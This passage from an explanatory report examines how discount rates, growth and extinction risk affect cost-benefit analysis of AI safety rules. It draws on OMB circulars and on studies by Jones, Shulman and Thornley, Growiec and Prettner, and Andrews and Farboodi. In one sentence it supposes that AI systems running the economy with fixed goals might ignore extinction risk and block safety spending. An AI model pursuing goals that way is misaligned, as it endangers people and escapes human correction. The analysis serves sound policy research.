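| | At 7% | At 3% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
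| Benefit if the loss would fall in 10 years | $5.1 billion | $7.4 billion | $8.2 billion |
| Benefit if it would fall in 50 years | $0.34 billion | $2.3 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Benefit if it would fall in 100 years | $0.01 billion | $0.52 billion | $1.4 billion |
| The rule stops passing at about | 44 years | 101 years | 151 years |

If the loss would come in ten years, the rule passes at every rate, with a benefit at least ten times the cost. At fifty years, it fails at 7% and passes easily at 3%, so an agency following the 2003 circular would have to report one result in favor and one against. At a hundred years, the rule barely passes at 3%. The agency could add the circular's sensitivity test for later generations. At 1%, for example, the benefit would be $3.7 billion.

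OMB's 2023 schedule of declining discount rates would make little difference compared with a flat 2% rate. The schedule stays at 2% until 2079, so it doesn't change the value of avoiding a loss fifty years from now. For a loss in 2126, it raises the benefit from $1.38 billion to $1.54 billion. Moving from a flat 3% to a flat 2% adds much more for the same loss, about $860 million.

The one percentage point is the weakest number in the calculation, because nobody can measure how much a rule reduces the chance of something that has never happened. An agency could instead ask how large the reduction must be for the rule to break even:

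- For a loss in 10 years, it is 0.10 percentage points at 7% and 0.06 at 2%.
- For a loss in 50 years, it is 1.5 points at 7% and 0.13 at 2%.
- For a loss in 100 years, it is 43 points at 7% and 0.36 at 2%.

Experts could easily disagree tenfold about how well the rule works. That disagreement would matter far more than the choice of discount rate for a loss in ten years, and about as much for a loss in fifty years. For a loss in a hundred years, using 7% almost guarantees that the rule fails a cost-benefit test, however well it works.

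The result also depends on where the loss would fall. The 2003 circular directs agencies to focus on effects on US citizens and residents and to report foreign effects separately, while the 2023 version gave them more room to count worldwide effects. If Americans would bear only a quarter of the $1 trillion loss, the domestic benefit is $2.5 billion before discounting. At a 3% rate, the rule would then pass only if the loss were less than about 54 years away, instead of 101.

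The result also depends on what the $500 million would otherwise have paid for. Suppose AI companies would have invested all of it at 7%. Under the simple shadow price method, the cost becomes 3.5 × $500 million, or $1.75 billion. With benefits discounted at 2%, the rule passes if the loss would come within about 88 years. If half the money would have come from consumption, the limit is about 110 years. Discounting at 7% gives a limit of 44 years.

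The gap comes from different assumptions about what investors do with their profits. Discounting at 7% for a century implies that they would have reinvested all their profits at 7% throughout, while the $3.50 figure assumes that they would have spent the profits each year. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since people reinvest some of their returns and spend the rest. The 7% calculation relies on the same doubtful assumption as the argument for ordinary investment over climate projects. For a loss many decades away, the shadow price method is a better way to count displaced investment, because the agency can state how much of the profit it expects people to reinvest and adjust the cost to match.

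## How does discounting work when AI may cause extinction or very fast growth?

The $1 trillion example left out deaths because lost lives are discounted differently from lost money. In the Ramsey formula, r = δ + ηg, the growth term ηg reflects that an extra dollar is worth less to richer people. But getting richer doesn't make a person's life matter less to them. So a government should discount a money loss at δ + ηg, and the wellbeing lost through deaths at δ alone.

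Suppose a policy removes a probability p of human extinction in year t. Let V be the wellbeing that extinction would destroy, and u′(c) the wellbeing that an extra dollar provides now. The policy is worth

p × e^(−δt) × V/u′(c)

dollars today. Dividing by u′(c) converts wellbeing into today's dollars. The growth term has dropped out because the policy protects people's lives in year t instead of giving them extra money.

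If δ is 1%, η is 2 and consumption grows by 2% a year, a loss of money a hundred years from now keeps 0.7% of its weight, while a loss of wellbeing keeps 37%, about 55 times as much.

US agencies usually convert lives into dollars first, using the value of a statistical life, currently around $10 million. This is the total that many people would pay for small cuts in their risk of death that together avert one expected death. This method gives the same answer as the formula if the agency raises the value as people get richer. In the example, the value should rise by 4% a year, which exactly cancels the growth term. An agency that applied today's $10 million to deaths a century away, then discounted at the full 5%, would undervalue those lives 55-fold.

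### Protecting people alive today

The Stanford economist Charles Jones estimated how much a society should spend on AI safety if it cares only about people already alive. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, modelled a society that divides its income between consumption and safety for several years, after which AI either causes extinction or doesn't. Spending x on safety leaves an extinction risk of

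p(x) = (1 − φ)p₀ + φp₀e^(−αx),

where p₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share that money can remove, and α is how well the money works. The best amount is the one at which another dollar of safety costs as much wellbeing now as it can be expected to protect later.

Jones's baseline assumptions were:

- AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in ten years, and spending can remove half of that risk.
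- Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part.
- A life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption. Jones cut this by a quarter because a typical 40-year-old would have 30 years left after a decade instead of 40.
- The yearly discount rate on wellbeing is about 1%, and η is 2.

With these numbers, the best policy was to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for ten years. Halving the risk lowered this to 8.3%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

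Jones derived a simple test for whether to spend anything on reducing the risk. Spending is worthwhile if the amount people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP, multiplied by the effectiveness of spending, is above 1. In the baseline, the amount is 0.6 and the effectiveness is 5, so the result is 3. Replacing the 1% discount rate with 7% lowers the result to about 1.7, so spending is still worthwhile even though almost nobody defends 7% as a rate of pure time preference.

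However, Jones's March 2025 draft appears to undercount the cost of safety spending tenfold, because it includes the risk reduction from ten years of spending but only one year of the cost. In the baseline, spending a full year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, would cut each person's risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth only $25,000 at $10 million per life. Yet the model's optimal spending totals more than a year's GDP. Counting all ten years of cost divides the test values by ten, to about 0.3 at 1% and 0.17 at 7%, so the best amount at the baseline is zero at either rate. The simulations use the same equation, so their 8.1% average is probably much too high.

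The case for safety spending can still hold after this correction, because the baseline risk is low compared with AI researchers' estimates. Jones cited a survey of more than 2,500 researchers in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With a 5% risk and the full cost counted, the model's best level of spending is about 8% of GDP a year at a 1% discount rate and 2% at a 7% rate. Cheap measures may also work far better per dollar than a program that costs a year's GDP.

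Suppose the hypothetical $500 million rule now protects about 340 million Americans from extinction in ten years, with Jones's values for their lives. At a 1% discount rate, the rule breaks even if it lowers the risk by one in 4.6 million. At 7%, it must lower the risk by one in 2.6 million. It is very hard to know whether any particular rule achieves this, but raising the discount rate from 1% to 7% changes the required reduction by less than a factor of two.

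### Counting future generations

A calculation that covers only living people gives little weight to distant dangers, even with no discounting, because most of today's adults will die within 60 years. A government that wants to prevent extinction in 2126 must therefore care about people who haven't been born.

Jones added one future generation, equal in size to the present population, and valued each new life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This raised the optimal level of spending on reducing AI risk from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. With the full cost counted, it rose from zero to about 5%, so including one more generation can determine whether any spending is worthwhile.

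The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group, asked for a zero discount rate on irreversible harms in its comment on the 2023 draft of Circular A-4. It argued that a resource is normally worth more now than later because people can invest it and end up with more, which they can't do with a resource that no longer exists.

That is a good reply to the argument from alternative investments, but it doesn't answer every reason to discount. The growth term still applies to a lost sum of money, even if the loss is permanent. For extinction, that term has already dropped out, so a zero rate means setting δ to zero. Ramsey's moral argument supports doing so whether or not the harm is reversible.

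A common objection to a zero discount rate for lives is that it seems to justify endless delay. If an agency discounts money at 3% but doesn't discount lives, it can invest a road safety budget for 24 years, double it, and save twice as many people. After that, the same reasoning would justify waiting again. The objection is much weaker for spending to prevent extinction, because the disaster may happen during the wait.

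The more serious difficulty is that a zero rate can make the future outweigh everything else. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argued that the usual longtermist case, which gives great weight to the far future, "overshoots", because if the loss of all future generations is overwhelmingly bad, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in extinction risk. Most voters would reject this, so they concluded that a democracy can't base its policy on the longtermist case.

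Shulman and Thornley thought ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justified spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They started with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which were 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply about a 17% chance of at least one catastrophe over the century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. They assumed that such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in one over the next decade, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

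These figures are informed guesses, and Shulman and Thornley called the AI estimate the most speculative. The risk over the next decade could also be well below the average for the century. Still, their approach has a practical advantage because officials can accept it without deciding how much unborn people matter.

Shulman and Thornley also claimed that this policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. That is plausible for dangers in the next few decades, when the same precautions protect both present and future people, but harder to believe for dangers a century away. They accepted some longtermist spending, such as on refuges to help civilization recover, but only as much as living people are willing to pay for.

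### Extinction risk inside the discount rate

Stern set δ at 0.1% to account for the risk of extinction, and Britain's Green Book also includes a catastrophe risk in its time preference rate.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, separated extinction risk from pure time preference. They multiplied wellbeing in year t by e^(−δt) for time preference and by M(t), the probability that humanity is still alive. If the yearly extinction risk is a constant m, then M(t) = e^(−mt) and the combined weight is e^(−(δ + m)t), so the risk has the same effect as raising the discount rate by m.

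This is reasonable when an agency evaluates a railway, which won't change the chance of extinction. But a safety rule may be worth having precisely because it lowers m, so the agency can't treat m as fixed. Suppose wellbeing is the same in every year that humanity survives. The future is then worth 1/(δ + m) years of present wellbeing, and halving a 1% extinction risk has these effects:

| Pure time preference (δ) | Value of the future if m = 1% | Value if m = 0.5% | Gain |
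|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 years | 200 years | 100% |
| 1% | 50 years | 67 years | 33% |
| 3% | 25 years | 29 years | 14% |

An agency that put the 1% risk into a fixed discount rate would miss these gains completely. It would also value distant benefits less when AI is more dangerous, even when evaluating a rule that makes AI safer. The agency should instead estimate the chance of survival in each year with and without the rule, and count the difference as a benefit.

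Extinction risk may also change as the economy grows. In one model that Growiec and Prettner discuss, it rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. People spend more on safety as they get richer, so the risk can eventually decline. If AI systems run the economy with fixed goals that ignore this risk, that spending may never happen.

The table also shows that the results depend heavily on δ. Growiec and Prettner noted that without discounting, a future in which humanity never dies out has infinite value, while one that ends at any date has finite value. A planner would then accept almost any sacrifice for a small chance of permanent survival, an extreme case of the overshoot that worried Shulman and Thornley.

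### Fast growth and money losses

AI could also make people much richer, which would lower the present value of preventing a future loss of money. With δ at zero and η at 2, growth of 2% a year gives a discount rate of 4%, and growth of 7% gives 14%. The table shows the expected benefit of making a $1 trillion loss one percentage point less likely, as in the earlier example.

| When the loss would fall | Growth of 2% (r = 4%) | Growth of 7% (r = 14%) |
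|---|---|---|
| In 10 years | $6.8 billion | $2.7 billion |
| In 50 years | $1.4 billion | $14 million |
| In 100 years | $198 million | $20,000 |

A rule costing $500 million to guard against a loss in fifty years easily passes a cost-benefit test with ordinary growth but fails badly with fast growth, which would make people about 29 times as rich by then. If the loss grows with the economy, fast growth reduces its present value less, because the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate rises only from 2% to 7%. The weight on lost lives is the same in both cases.

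If the two growth rates are equally likely, the agency should average the present values, as Weitzman argued for uncertain rates. The expected benefit in fifty years is then about $710 million, and the rule still passes. But this assumes the loss is equally likely in both cases, and some AI disasters may require systems powerful enough to also speed up growth. If the loss can happen only in the fast-growth case, the agency should discount it at 14%, but it should use a much lower rate if the disaster would itself leave people poor.

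Growth also raises the stakes of extinction, since richer people have more wellbeing to lose, but how much more depends on η. Growiec and Prettner pointed out that when η is above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit, however rich people become. Even an enormous boom then adds only a limited amount to V, so a planner would accept little extinction risk to get it. When η is 1 or less, there is no limit, so the gains from growth can outweigh a substantial risk. Growiec and Prettner preferred values above 1, which fit most estimates of how individuals treat risk.

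### What interest rates reveal about AI

An agency could look at bond yields, which reflect investors' forecasts, instead of forecasting growth itself. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, predicted that yields would rise if investors expected AI to transform the world, because people have less reason to save if they expect to be rich or to die. With δ at 1% and η at 1, growth of 30% a year would imply a real interest rate of 31%. Chow and his colleagues also found that countries with higher expected growth tend to have higher real interest rates.

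Bond markets have so far moved the other way. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which leading AI companies released major models. In the July 2026 version of the paper, long-term Treasury yields fell around these dates and stayed lower for weeks. At some maturities, the average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected general AI to arrive sooner.

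The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. For all the releases together, the fall was statistically significant within 15 trading days on either side, but not within 30 once Andrews and Farboodi adjusted for testing many bonds. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, found a similar pattern with three-day windows. Their estimate of the real short-term rate that investors expect in the long run fell by 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in total around AI releases, even though it rose by about one point overall after 2020. Their results suggest that something other than AI news caused the rise.

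Yields might have fallen because investors became less hopeful about growth or less afraid of extinction. Andrews and Farboodi calculated that the first explanation would require expected growth to fall by 0.049 percentage points per release, or about 1.5 points over all 30 releases. That is hard to believe because the largest falls in yields followed good news about AI progress.

The precautionary term in Gollier's formula means that uncertainty could keep yields low despite high expected growth. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) used technology companies' huge investments to infer how much growth those companies expect. They estimated long-term growth of about 7% a year on average, with so much uncertainty that the risk-free rate rose by only half a percentage point. The plain Ramsey formula with η at 1 would give a rise of five points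 if growth went from 2% to 7%. But in Andrews and Farboodi's model, changes in uncertainty explained little of the fall in yields around AI releases.

The effect of AI on interest rates also depends heavily on who expects to benefit. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* describes a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. In the model, AI shifts wealth toward people who own risky assets such as shares. Workers who don't own them may expect to become poorer, so they buy safe bonds to protect themselves. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), found the opposite. There, people compete for wealth because it will determine their share of AI labor, and one-year rates rise to between 10% and 16%.

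Yields could also fall because faster growth would bring in more tax revenue and make government debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this, since the price of insurance against a US default barely moved. They couldn't determine which of the remaining explanations was right.

This makes Treasury yields a poor guide to discounting the effects of AI. A low yield may mean that growth will be slow, or that growth will be fast but many households expect to miss out. The benefits of a rule that protects those households should be discounted at a low rate even if the average person becomes rich, while the benefits of a rule that protects the profits of AI company owners should be discounted at a higher rate. A thirty-year average of past yields, like the one OMB used in 2023, also responds very slowly to new expectations about AI.

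Using market yields to set the discount rate is even more misleading when the risk is extinction. If investors came to expect a disaster in twenty years, they would save less and yields would rise. An agency that followed the market would then raise its discount rate and put less value on preventing the disaster. When agencies evaluate rules meant to prevent extinction, they should choose δ openly and estimate the danger separately.
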